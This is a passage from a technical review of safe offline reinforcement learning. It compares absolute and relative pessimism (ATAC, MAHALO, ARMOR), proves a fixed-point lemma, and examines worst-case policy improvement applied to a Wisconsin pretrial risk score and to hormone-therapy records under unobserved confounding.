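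Of the values of $\beta$ that Cheng and colleagues tried, $\beta = 0$ gave the best final policy on three of the datasets where the final absolute policies fell short: halfcheetah-medium, halfcheetah-medium-expert and hopper-medium-expert. The rewards play no part in training when $\beta = 0$.

A plot also shows the scores of both versions across the whole range of $\beta$, using the best of the nine saved policies. On one hopper dataset, the relative version beat the logging policy for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only in a narrow band. At very large $\beta$, the relative version could score below the logging policy, as the finite-sample bound allows.

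A harsher test of the relative version covers every setting, seed and training epoch after the first 100, including policies that had not finished training. More than half of these policies beat the logging policy on 11 of the 16 datasets without human data, but more than half did worse on the other five. The worst result was on hammer-expert, where the median policy's return was 60% below the logging policy's. The test shows how far the practical algorithm can depart from its theory. It doesn't show which kind of pessimism departs further, because Cheng and colleagues report no such figures for the absolute version.

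Medians also don't show how poorly the unlucky runs did. Even with the best $\beta$, a quarter of the relative version's final policies on door-expert scored about 75 or less, while the logging policy scored 100.5.

Cheng and colleagues propose tuning the algorithm by starting at $\beta = 0$, where the policy imitates current practice, then raising $\beta$ gradually and stopping when performance drops. If the theory holds, none of the policies along the way is much worse than current practice. But the hospital would learn that $\beta$ is too large only by treating patients with the resulting policy, and it would need enough patients at each setting to tell a real drop from chance. The absolute version lacks this starting point because it doesn't return to current practice at $\beta = 0$.

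### When the logging policy isn't a candidate

The largest failures have nothing to do with $\beta$. On pen-human, the relative version scored 53.1, while the people who produced the data scored 207.8. None of the other algorithms with published scores on the human datasets matched the logging policy either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their candidate policies didn't include one that acts as the people did. In that case, the safety proof fails at its last step, because the trained policy still scores at least as high as every other candidate, but no candidate is certain to score zero.

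The candidates in these experiments were Gaussian policies, which draw each action from a bell curve whose center depends on the current state. Suppose half of the physicians give a certain kind of patient 10 mg of a drug and the other half give 30 mg. A bell curve has only one peak, and one fitted to these records would be centered on 20 mg, a dose no physician chose. Cheng and colleagues tested only the center of each bell curve, so every such patient would receive 20 mg.

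They also point out that people may act on what happened earlier, while the candidates use only the current state. In an MDP this should matter less than it seems because, by a standard result, any policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart that visits each state and takes each action there just as often, and therefore has the same return. But that counterpart may mix very different actions in one state, which again a single bell curve can't represent.

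Plain imitation scored only 34.4 on pen-human, which supports their explanation. A guarantee that depends on copying the logging policy offers no protection if copying fails. A hospital would have the same problem if its physicians relied on how a patient looked and the charts didn't record it. Before optimizing anything, the hospital could check for this by training a policy to imitate its physicians and comparing the two.

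Even when the logging policy is one of the candidates, the guarantee applies only to that policy. Extending the guarantee to a baseline that didn't produce the data requires a different loss function.

### A second comparison, with missing rewards

*MAHALO* (Li, Boots and Cheng, 2023) extends ATAC to incomplete records. For example, a hospital might have treatment charts for all its patients but outcome scores for only a few. The method trains a third function to predict rewards, alongside the policy and the critic. This function must fit the recorded rewards, with a weight $\alpha$, and can be as pessimistic as the critic where none are recorded.

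The relative version keeps its guarantee that, for any fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the possible loss against the logging policy shrinks to zero as both kinds of records accumulate. Li and colleagues also built an absolute version, which has no such guarantee. They report that it was "more sensitive to hyperparameter choices" but publish no figures on this sensitivity.

They compared the versions in five settings with different information missing, such as the actions in the expert's records or most of the rewards. Averaged over the five settings, the scores were:

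| Robot | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| hopper | 101.2 | 103.8 |
| walker2d | 94.5 | 94.9 |
| halfcheetah | 56.7 | 33.7 |

The absolute version did as well as the relative version on two robots and much worse on halfcheetah. Li and colleagues attribute the halfcheetah result to PSPI itself, since it had also scored below ATAC on that robot in 2022. This comparison is less controlled than the earlier one because the two versions used different ratios of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ and different ranges of $\beta$. It also omits the logging policy's score, so it doesn't show whether either version was safe.

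In their theory, the absolute version has one advantage. Its bound on the shortfall from another policy depends on how well the recorded rewards cover what that policy does. The relative version's bound also depends on how well they cover what the logging policy does, because estimating a policy's difference from the logging policy involves both returns. When most rewards are missing, the logging policy's return may be poorly measured, and comparing a new policy with it adds uncertainty that the absolute version avoids.

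### More recent evidence

The scores from 2022 and 2023 are too old to rank current methods, but choosing how cautious to be is still a problem. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) studies it in TD3+BC, a widely used method that maximizes a critic's values while penalizing the squared distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. On nine D4RL tasks, TD3+BC's mean score was 66.6 with a strong penalty, 41.9 with a moderate one and 19.3 with a weak one. In the weakest range, two-thirds of the task-setting combinations scored below 20.

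Choi and colleagues raised the mean to 79.9 in the moderate range and 41.4 in the weak range by dividing the change into four smaller steps, each anchored to the policy from the step before. They didn't compare absolute with relative pessimism. TD3+BC has no adversarial critic, and its penalty depends only on how far an action is from the recorded ones, whether or not the change looks like an improvement based on the rewards.

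The adversarial approach is still in use. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) lists ATAC among the methods closest to its own and interprets an existing training method for language models as a similar max-min game with an added term for imitating the data.

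## A baseline policy that the data do not cover

ATAC is designed to avoid doing worse than the policy that produced the data, but an organization may want to use a different baseline. If the hospital's baseline is a guideline newer than its charts, a new policy has to do at least as well as the guideline, even where the guideline prescribes a treatment that appears in no chart. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the same situation in robotics, where the recorded movements often come from a different task. Its method, ARMOR, maximizes worst-case improvement over any baseline the user chooses.

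### Five cells in a row

Bhardwaj and colleagues explain the idea with a row of five cells. A robot starts in the middle cell and can move left or right. It earns 0.1 for reaching the left end and 1.0 for reaching the right end. Both ends are two moves away, so we can ignore discounting, which would reduce both rewards by the same factor. The logging policy always moves left, so the data contain no moves to the right. The baseline always moves right, which is the best policy, although nobody knows this in advance.

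The data don't show what happens to the right of the middle cell. Many models are therefore plausible, but two are enough to show how the criteria differ. In the true model, moving right works, while in the other, the robot can't leave the next cell to the right once it enters.

| | Return in the true model | Return in the dead-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Always left (logging policy) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
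| Always right (baseline) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Left minus right | −0.9 | +0.1 |

The max-min policy always moves left, because any chance of moving right lowers its return in the dead-end model. It earns 0.1, which is 0.9 less than the baseline but the same as the logging policy. Comparing it with the logging policy would therefore not reveal a problem, unlike in Problem A and the problem of the two offers, where the max-min policy did worse than the logging policy.

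Maximizing worst-case improvement gives the opposite choice. If the robot moves left with probability $p$ at the start, its improvement over the baseline is $-0.9p$ in the true model and $+0.1p$ in the dead-end model. The worst case is $-0.9p$, which is highest at $p = 0$. Whenever the new policy departs from the baseline, the adversary can pick the model in which the baseline would have reached the right end, so the only way to avoid a worst-case loss is to copy the baseline where there are no data.

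More records wouldn't change either choice, since both models fit any number of moves to the left equally well. The example also works when the rewards are unknown. The adversary then picks a model in which the right end is reachable and has the highest plausible reward, and the robot again copies the baseline.

If the dead end is real, a robot that copies the baseline earns 0, as the baseline would, while the logging policy would have earned 0.1. Matching the baseline in the true model requires always moving right, and matching the logging policy in the dead-end model requires always moving left. No policy can do both, so the user has to choose which one to match. The minimax-regret policy is a compromise that moves right 90% of the time and earns 0.91 in the true model, which is still less than the baseline.

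Always returning the baseline would have done just as well here. Maximizing worst-case improvement differs from that when the data show that part of the baseline is wrong. Suppose the guideline is to give mildly ill patients a new drug that no chart records and severely ill patients drug A, although thousands of charts show that severely ill patients do better on drug B. If each patient receives only one treatment, maximizing worst-case improvement keeps the new drug for mild cases and switches severe cases to B. Max-min would also switch severe cases to B, but it would withdraw the new drug from mild cases because the drug's worst plausible effect is very bad.

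### Weak and strong improvement

Xie and colleagues call the two kinds of protection weak and strong policy improvement. Both guarantee that any shortfall from the baseline shrinks to zero as records accumulate. Weak improvement guarantees this only when the baseline is the logging policy, as with ATAC and baseline bootstrapping. Strong improvement guarantees it for any candidate policy the user chooses as the baseline, regardless of which policy produced the data. They also call the improvement robust if it holds for a range of settings that the user knows before training.

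The safety proof in the 2016 study by Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh makes no assumption about which policy produced the data, so it already gives strong improvement, although Bhardwaj and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, earlier robust guarantees covered only the logging policy. ARMOR adds a version of the guarantee for problems with too many states to count, and a practical algorithm.

### What the guarantee requires

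ARMOR starts with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate models and keeps those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one:

$$\mathcal{U} = \left\{ M \in \mathcal{M} : \ell(M) \ge \max_{M' \in \mathcal{M}} \ell(M') - \alpha \right\}$$

The score $\ell(M)$ is the logarithm of the probability that $M$ assigns to the recorded transitions, minus a penalty for errors in predicting rewards. Under three conditions, the learned policy's return is at least as high as the baseline's with probability at least $1-\delta$.

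The first is that the true model belongs to $\mathcal{U}$. This requires the true model to be in the class $\mathcal{M}$ and $\alpha$ to be at least a constant times $\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of candidate models. For the transitions, this threshold comes from a likelihood ratio, the probability of the recorded transitions under a candidate $M$ divided by their probability under the true model. The ratio averages 1 over the datasets that the true model could produce, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $|\mathcal{M}|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal{M}|$. The probability that it does so for at least one of the $|\mathcal{M}|$ candidates is therefore at most $\delta$.

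With a million candidates and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 17, however many records there are. As records accumulate, the scores of wrong models fall further behind and these models leave the set, but only if the data include situations where their predictions are wrong. Choosing $\alpha$ too large is also safe, because a larger set still contains the true model, but the policy then improves less on the baseline.

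The second condition is that the baseline is one of the candidate policies. If the closest candidate only approximates the baseline, the possible loss grows with the approximation error.

The third is that the algorithm finds the worst plausible model for each policy. If the adversary misses that model, the policy can look better than it is. In the five-cell problem, for example, if the adversary considered only the dead-end model, always moving left would appear to improve on the baseline by 0.1, but the robot would lose 0.9. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee would fail if the adversary were too weak. This is a serious limitation, since finding the worst model exactly is NP-hard even for problems with few states.

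A separate theorem compares ARMOR's policy $\hat\pi$ with any other candidate policy $\pi$. With $\alpha$ at the threshold and $n$ records,

$$J_{M^*}(\pi) - J_{M^*}(\hat\pi) \le O\!\left(\left(\sqrt{C(\pi)} + \sqrt{C(\pi_B)}\right)\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

where $C$ is a form of the concentrability coefficient and is large for policies that the data cover poorly. The baseline's own coefficient appears in the bound. In the five-cell problem it is infinite, because the dead-end model is wrong only where there are no data. The theorem then promises nothing about how ARMOR compares with always moving left, even though the data cover that policy perfectly.

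### The test on 14 datasets

The practical version of ARMOR adds a third neural network, a model of the environment, to ATAC's policy and critic. During training, the algorithm simulates both the new policy and the baseline in this model, so the critic can compare their choices in states that the data do not cover. Penalties replace the strict limit $\alpha$, and a weight $\beta$ again controls how pessimistic the algorithm is.

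Bhardwaj and colleagues tested strong improvement on 14 of the D4RL datasets. Six were the medium and medium-replay datasets for the three walking and running robots, and eight were robotic-hand datasets collected from people or derived from human data. For the baseline, they trained a policy to imitate an expert using a separate dataset, so it took actions that the 14 datasets didn't cover.

| Result | Datasets | Criterion |
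|---|---|---|
| ARMOR no worse than the baseline | 14 of 14 | Their confidence intervals overlap, or ARMOR's is higher |
| ARMOR strictly better than the baseline | 5 of 14 | The lower end of ARMOR's interval is above the upper end of the baseline's |

On 12 of the 14 datasets, the expert baseline was also strictly better than the policy ARMOR had learned from the same data with a copy of the logging policy as its baseline. These datasets resemble the five-cell problem, since the data alone lead to a worse policy than the one the user already has. The hand tasks are the clearest cases. Without the expert baseline, ARMOR had scored 1.9 on the human records for hammering a nail, 6.3 on those for opening a door and 0.4 on those for moving a ball.

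The count of 14 is weaker evidence than it looks, because overlapping intervals show only that the experiment didn't detect a loss. Wide intervals overlap easily, and the paper's main comparison averages only four runs per dataset. A method that always returned the baseline would also have passed on all 14. The five clear improvements over an expert baseline are more informative, because they meet a strict criterion and show that ARMOR did more than copy the baseline.

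The test supports the use of an outside baseline, but it doesn't compare the two kinds of pessimism, since it includes no max-min method.

To meet the second condition, ARMOR learned a correction to add to the baseline's action, so that a correction of zero reproduces the baseline exactly. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried starting from a policy trained to imitate the baseline in the states that the data contain. This worked on some tasks, but on others the policy performed far below the baseline. A policy trained this way can't learn what the baseline does in states outside the data.

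An appendix reports the same experiment with very poor baselines. One imitated random behavior, and the other chose the smallest or largest recorded action with equal probability. Both scored between −1.0 and 1.2 on the datasets below. The table shows the range of ARMOR's scores over ten values of $\beta$, next to its score with a copy of the logging policy as the baseline. That score comes from the version that learns corrections, which did worse than the standard version.

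| Dataset | Logging policy | ARMOR with copied baseline | ARMOR with random baseline | ARMOR with smallest-or-largest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.2 | 65.3 | 1.3 to 40.8 | 5.0 to 37.0 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 79.0 | 0.0 to 23.6 | 12.0 to 55.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.6 | 45.2 | −0.7 to 1.2 | 3.8 to 19.1 |

ARMOR nearly always matched or beat the two poor baselines, usually by a wide margin. But with either baseline, it stayed below the logging policy on all three datasets at every value of $\beta$. This can happen in theory when the data don't cover the baseline, as in the dead-end model, although imperfect training may have contributed. A hospital that asked only for improvement over a bad guideline could end up with worse care than the care recorded in its old charts.

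### The fixed-point lemma

Xie and colleagues prove that even if ARMOR's policy never does worse than its baseline, repeatedly running the method on the same data, with each new policy as the next baseline, isn't guaranteed to bring any further gain. They call a policy a fixed point if maximizing worst-case improvement over it can produce the same policy. This happens when no other policy has a higher return in every plausible model.

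The lemma covers every criterion that selects a policy by maximizing

$$\min_{M \in \mathcal{U}'} \left[J_M(\pi) - b(M)\right]$$

for some benchmark $b(M)$ and some part $\mathcal{U}'$ of the uncertainty set. Any policy $\pi$ that such a criterion selects is a fixed point.

To prove it, suppose another policy $\bar\pi$ has a worst-case improvement of $\epsilon > 0$ over $\pi$. Then $J_M(\bar\pi) \ge J_M(\pi) + \epsilon$ in every plausible model. Subtracting $b(M)$ from both sides and taking the minimum over $\mathcal{U}'$ gives

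$$\min_{M \in \mathcal{U}'} \left[J_M(\bar\pi) - b(M)\right] \;\ge\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}'} \left[J_M(\pi) - b(M)\right] + \epsilon$$

But $\pi$ maximizes this minimum, so no such $\bar\pi$ exists. The largest worst-case improvement over $\pi$ is therefore zero, and $\pi$ attains it. Conversely, if $\pi$ is a fixed point, it maximizes the expression with $b(M) = J_M(\pi)$ and $\mathcal{U}' = \mathcal{U}$.

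Setting $b(M) = 0$ gives the max-min policy. Therefore, if a baseline earns more than the max-min policy in the true model, it must earn no more than that policy in some other plausible model, which in the five-cell problem is the dead-end model. This means the data can never prove that the max-min policy is worse than the baseline, even when it is. Proof requires new evidence, and in the five-cell problem one recorded trip to the right end would be enough.

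Other choices of $b$ and $\mathcal{U}'$ show that minimax-regret policies and ARMOR's own policies are fixed points too. The best policy for any single plausible model, even the most optimistic one, is also a fixed point. In Problem A, every mixture of the two drugs is a fixed point, because changing the mixture raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. Being a fixed point therefore means only that the data don't establish that some other policy is better.

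The lemma also permits ties. Suppose policies A and B both earn 2 in one model, but in the other A earns 2 and B earns 5. Max-min may choose A, although B is never worse. A sensible implementation would break such ties, for example by taking the policy with the higher return in the nominal model.

A fixed point can stop being one when new data shrink the uncertainty set. In the two-offer problem, the logging mixture stops being a fixed point once offer 2 is better in every plausible model.

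Xie and colleagues conclude that maximizing return and minimizing regret are different goals, and that neither is better in itself. The difference matters little if a learner can experiment, because the learner can eventually find out which model is true. With a fixed dataset, some uncertainty may never go away, and each criterion is then the best by its own measure, by definition. They likewise regard the baseline as part of the goal rather than a setting to tune. The choice is still not arbitrary for an organization that already knows which policy it must not fall below.

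### Optimistic rules with the same worst-case regret

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proved a result that seems to deny pessimism any advantage. They studied bandit problems in which a rule must pick one action from $k$ after seeing $n_i$ records of each action $i$. The rules they compared pick the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

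where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average recorded reward. A negative $c$ gives the pessimistic lower-confidence-bound rule, $c = 0$ a neutral rule, and a positive $c$ an optimistic rule that favors actions with few records. Xiao and colleagues measured regret, the expected shortfall from the best action, in the worst possible problem. For any $c$ within the usual confidence width, the worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any rule can achieve.

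The two-offer problem, with half-widths of 0.049 and 0.148, shows why. The pessimistic rule picks offer 1 even if offer 2's average is up to 0.099 higher. Each average may also be wrong by up to its half-width, so the rule can lose up to $0.099 + 0.049 + 0.148 = 0.296$ compared with the better offer. The optimistic rule can lose the same amount by picking offer 2 when its average is up to 0.099 lower. The neutral rule can lose up to 0.197. All three losses depend mainly on the number of records for the offer with fewer, which no rule can do much about.

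The rules can still perform differently on a given problem. The pessimistic rule does well if the data contain many records of at least one good action. The optimistic rule needs many records of every action that is worse than some good one, so that none of them looks good by chance. Xiao and colleagues show that the first condition is easier to meet. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the other five have one each, the pessimistic rule has the lower regret bound with probability at least 99.6%. With two actions, each rule is better about half the time.

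They also prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable regret on every problem. But when a rule's regret is divided by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, while the other two can be arbitrarily bad. This standard requires low regret where the best action has many records and allows high regret where it has few, so it suits a logging policy that was already good.

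As Xie and colleagues point out, these rules are pessimistic or optimistic about return, while the result judges them by regret. It says nothing against max-min as a way to secure a high worst-case return. It also doesn't concern losses to the logging policy, which can rank the rules differently. For the company's actual averages of 0.50 and 0.58, the largest losses that the intervals allow are:

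| Rule | Choice | Loss to the better offer | Loss to the logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Offer 1 | 0.277 | 0.028 |
| Neutral or optimistic | Offer 2 | 0.117 | 0.105 |
| Worst-case improvement | 90% offer 1, 10% offer 2 | 0.249 | 0 |

The pessimistic rule has the largest possible loss relative to the better offer, but a much smaller loss relative to the logging policy than the neutral and optimistic rules. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) uses loss relative to the logging policy as a second measure of performance, because worst-case regret can't distinguish the rules when there is no chance to experiment. If one action is untried and all the others have many records, the optimistic rule picks the untried one, however good the others are.

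Sentenac and colleagues also explain why other researchers had found pessimism optimal in regret. Those researchers' proofs assume that the best action is not too rare in the data, while Xiao and colleagues consider every possible problem.

Pessimism about return is still not justified in general when an average replaces the worst case. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) assigns probabilities to the plausible models and concludes that lower-confidence-bound rules are not generally suited to minimizing regret under those probabilities. It proposes minimizing an upper bound on the regret directly, and reports tighter guarantees and better experimental results.

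## Changing a decision rule already used in courts and clinics

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and invented examples. Researchers have also applied worst-case improvement to a scoring system in a Wisconsin court and to records of hormone treatment. In both problems, only one decision is made for each person. But some of the uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, because the court's rule makes no exceptions and the medical records omit some of the reasons for treatment.

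### A court rule without exceptions

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, study the Public Safety Assessment, which helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial. One part of it warns the judge that an arrestee may commit a new violent crime. It adds up points:

| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Current offense is violent | 2, or 3 if the arrestee is 20 or younger |
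| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |

The system flags everyone with 4 or more points and nobody else. The records therefore contain no cases in which a judge saw a flag for someone with 3 points, or no flag for someone with 5. For any rule that flags different people, the concentrability coefficient is infinite, which rules out reliable improvement without further assumptions.

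The data come from an experiment that randomized, in each case, whether one judge saw the system's scores and recommendations. Of the 1,891 arrestees, 109 later committed a new violent crime. The experiment did not randomize what the system recommended, so it measures the effect of showing "no flag" only for people with up to 3 points and of showing a flag only for people with 4 or more, each compared with showing nothing.

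To say anything about other rules, Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that these effects change gradually with the number of points. Let $\tau(a,x)$ be the effect on the chance of avoiding a violent crime, for people with $x$ points, of showing a flag ($a=1$) or no flag ($a=0$). The assumption is

$$|\tau(a,x) - \tau(a,x')| \le \lambda_a\,|x - x'|$$

They set each $\lambda_a$ to three times the largest difference between the estimated effects at neighboring scores, which gives $\lambda_0 = 0.047$ and $\lambda_1 = 1.3$. The effect of showing no flag for someone with 5 points must then be within 0.094 of the effect for someone with 3, before allowing for sampling error. For new flags, the assumption barely restricts the effect, because an effect on a probability always lies between −1 and 1. The large $\lambda_1$ comes from a jump in the estimates between 5 and 6 points, but the reported percentages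 imply that only about 15 arrestees had 6 points.

The uncertainty set contains all effects that satisfy this assumption and lie within an 80% confidence band around the estimates.

### How the new rule depends on costs

A flag may lead to detention, which burdens the county, the arrestee and the arrestee's community. Ben-Michael and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to a flag and vary the loss assigned to a violent crime. They look for a new threshold and, separately, for new point values. They also consider a matrix that uses two other scores to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature.

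| What could change | Change found | When the existing rule stays |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the flag | From 4 to 6 points, which removes 95% of flags | A violent crime costs at least 11 times as much as a flag |
| Points for each risk factor | Fewer flags, with less weight on prior violent convictions | A violent crime costs at least 5 times as much as a flag |
| Points, with the cost on cash bail instead of the flag | None | At every confidence level above zero |
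| Bail matrix | More releases if a violent crime costs no more than cash bail | When a violent crime costs clearly more |

Removing a flag reduces the loss by 1 for certain but may cause more violent crime. If a crime adds $u$ to the loss and the worst plausible increase in its probability is $\Delta$, the change is safe as long as $u\Delta < 1$. The switch back to the old threshold at $u = 11$ implies that $\Delta$ averages about 9 percentage points over the removed flags. Only 5.8% of all arrestees in the study committed a new violent crime, so this worst-case increase reflects the limits of the records rather than the likely effect of the change.

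If a violent crime counts as 8 times as bad as a flag, the threshold analysis removes nearly all flags, while the points analysis changes nothing. The points analysis assumes that each risk factor contributes separately to the effect, and it chooses from a different set of rules. Its estimates for flagged people are also very uncertain. Each result is safe under its own assumptions, but we can't tell from the records which assumptions hold for decisions the system has never made.

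The third row of the table matters most to a court, because a flag does harm mainly by changing the judge's decisions. The assessment had only small effects on those decisions and on arrestees' behavior, and the data could not show that any new set of points would be an improvement.

### Why the criteria coincide in court

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their method both as max-min and as minimizing worst-case regret relative to the existing rule. The two are equivalent here because the existing rule's performance can be measured directly from the records. In the experiment, they measure improvement over showing the judge nothing. This doesn't change which rule the method selects, because the randomized comparison also determines the existing rule's advantage over showing nothing.

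This argument assumes unlimited data, since 1,891 cases give only an estimate of the existing rule's return. The method preserves the equivalence by treating that estimate as exact. Where the new rule agrees with the old one, it uses the recorded outcomes, and where they disagree, it uses the worst plausible effect. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2016 approximation is similar but has no safety guarantee. For single decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues prove one. With probability at least $1-\alpha-\delta$, the new rule's loss relative to the old one is at most

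$$8C\,\mathcal{R}_n(\Pi) + 14C\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level of the band, $C$ is the largest size of any single payoff, and $\mathcal{R}_n(\Pi)$ measures how easily the candidate rules can fit random noise.

With 1,891 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is about $0.56C$. If a violent crime counts as 10 times as bad as a flag, this term allows a loss of 5.6 per arrestee. With the same weighting, all the violent crimes in the study amount to a loss of only about 0.58 per arrestee. As with baseline bootstrapping, the guarantee is far too loose to protect anyone at this sample size, so the new rule's safety depends on how cautious the method is in practice.

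### Reasons for treatment that the records omit

Physicians, unlike the court's system, treat some patients but not others who have the same recorded condition. But they may have reasons that aren't recorded in the charts, and confounding occurs if those reasons also affect how the patients fare.

Suppose half of the patients with some illness receive a drug. Of those who receive it, 60% recover, compared with 40% of the others. The drug may still do nothing. If half of all patients would recover with or without it, and physicians give it to 60% of those patients and 40% of the rest, the recovery rates will be the same as if the drug had caused the difference. Collecting more charts of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations.

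Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, limit how strong such hidden reasons can be. Let $\hat e$ be the probability of treatment given what the charts record, and $e$ the probability given also how the patient would fare. They assume that the odds of treatment differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e/(1-e)}{\hat e/(1-\hat e)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

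At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no confounding. In the example, $\hat e$ is 50%, so $\Gamma = 1.5$ lets $e$ range from 40% to 60%, a range just wide enough to include the model in which the drug is useless.

These probabilities determine how much each record counts. A treated patient who had a 40% chance of treatment stands for 2.5 patients like them, while one who had a 60% chance stands for about 1.7. The adversary picks a weight $W_i$ for each patient within the limits that $\Gamma$ allows, and the new policy $\pi$ minimizes the largest possible regret against the baseline $\pi_0$:

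$$\min_\pi \max_W \sum_t \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} W_i\,\left[\pi(t\mid X_i)-\pi_0(t\mid X_i)\right]Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} W_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the treatment that patient $i$ received, $X_i$ is what the charts record about the patient, and $Y_i$ is an outcome for which lower values are better, such as blood pressure. Dividing by the sum of the weights means that only the patients' relative weights matter.

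Kallus and Zhou usually take treating no one as the baseline. Its return is uncertain too, since untreated patients may differ from treated ones, and the criteria can therefore disagree. At $\Gamma = 2$, the limit on the odds gives these ranges in the example:

| | Lowest recovery rate | Highest recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 45% | 70% |
| Treat no one | 30% | 55% |

The max-min policy treats everyone, because the worst-case recovery rate is 45% with the drug and 30% without it. But the drug could lower the recovery rate from 55% to 45%, so the policy that maximizes worst-case improvement treats no one. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* notes that the two criteria lead to the same policy when there is no confounding.

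A baseline of treating no one differs from what the physicians did. Half of their patients recovered, and that rate could fall to 30% if the hospital stopped using the drug. Kallus and Zhou intend the baseline to be the current standard of care, but their guarantee covers only the baseline that the user names. If physicians choose well whom to treat, treating everyone and treating no one may both do worse than the physicians.

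Kallus and Zhou prove that if the baseline is one of the candidate policies and $\Gamma$ is large enough, the learned policy can do worse than the baseline by at most a sampling error that shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. More data reduce this error, but they don't narrow the range of values that confounding allows or determine the right $\Gamma$.

One way to choose $\Gamma$ is to leave out a recorded variable, such as a diagnosis, and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. That change gives a plausible limit if the unrecorded reasons are no more important than the variable. Analysts still have to judge whether this is true, because nobody has measured those reasons.

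### Hormone therapy

Hormone replacement therapy shows what this kind of error can do. An observational study in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research program, suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In a parallel randomized trial, researchers stopped the treatment early because heart disease was more common among the women receiving it. Prescriptions later fell by 80%. The women who chose the therapy in the observational study may have had healthier habits that the records did not capture.

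Kallus and Zhou trained policies on records of 48,458 women from the observational study and tested them on 13,594 women from the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, with 0.5 to 1.5 points subtracted for each treated woman to represent the therapy's other benefits. Because that adjustment was invented, the test is partly synthetic and doesn't show who should receive hormones.

With a credit of 0.93, two standard methods that assume no confounding did worse than treating no one. Depending on $\Gamma$, the robust method ranged from 0.47 points better than treating no one to 0.25 points worse. With a small credit, it mostly treated no one and avoided the harm that the standard methods caused. With a large credit, treating many women was the better policy, so the robust method's conservatism became a disadvantage.

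The results don't establish the safety guarantee that Kallus and Zhou claim for the method. With a credit of 1.43, some values of $\Gamma$ gave policies that were about 0.5 points worse than treating no one. The differences are also small relative to chance variation. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is typical at this age, comparing all the treated women in the trial with all the untreated ones gives a standard error of about 0.3 points.

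Leaving out most of the recorded variables changed the odds of treatment by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although age mattered more. By the method's own estimates, a policy trained with a confounding limit of $\Gamma = 1.05$ could do much worse than the baseline if the true limit were between 1.1 and 1.2. A policy trained with $\Gamma = 1.14$ stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if confounding was weaker. A clinic using the method should therefore check its policy against stronger confounding than it expects.

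*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* later reported simulations in which its estimator remained robust as confounding grew, while Kallus and Zhou's did not.

### Never worse on average, and with what probability

The court and clinic methods both aim to keep the average outcome across the population from getting worse. Their guarantees hold only with a certain probability, because the sample may be unrepresentative. If many courts ran the same experiment and each used a method that was safe with 80% probability, up to one in five could adopt a rule that was worse on average than its old one, and a court that ran the experiment once wouldn't know whether it was among them.

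This probability doesn't include the chance that an assumption is wrong, so a stated confidence of 95% is not a 95% chance that the policy is safe. If the effect of a flag changes abruptly with the number of points, or if $\Gamma$ is too small, the new rule may be worse than the old one no matter how much data the court or clinic collects.

### Never worse for any group

An improvement on average can make a group worse off. Suppose a hospital considers replacing drug A, its current treatment, with drug B:

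| Patients | Share of all patients | Recover on A | Recover on B | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 80% | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| Severe cases | 20% | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| All | 100% | 66% | 70% | +4 |

The switch raises the overall recovery rate, so it satisfies the definition of a safe policy, but it harms severely ill patients. To rule this out, the hospital can require the worst-case improvement to be at least zero within each group $g$:

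$$\min_{g}\;\min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \left[J_{M,g}(\pi) - J_{M,g}(\pi_B)\right] \ge 0$$

where $J_{M,g}$ is the average return for patients in group $g$. Giving B only to mild cases meets this condition and raises the overall rate to 74%.

That solution works only if we know which patients are severely ill and are allowed to treat them differently. The Wisconsin system uses age but not gender or race. If a new threshold helped men and harmed women, the system could not fix this by using a different threshold for each gender.

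Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't protect subgroups, and that adding such protection may reduce the overall gain. Protecting subgroups also takes more data, because a group with a fifth of the records has confidence intervals about 2.2 times as wide as the whole population's, before correcting for testing several groups at once. A hospital that insists on proof for every small group may therefore never change its treatment.

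### Never worse for any person

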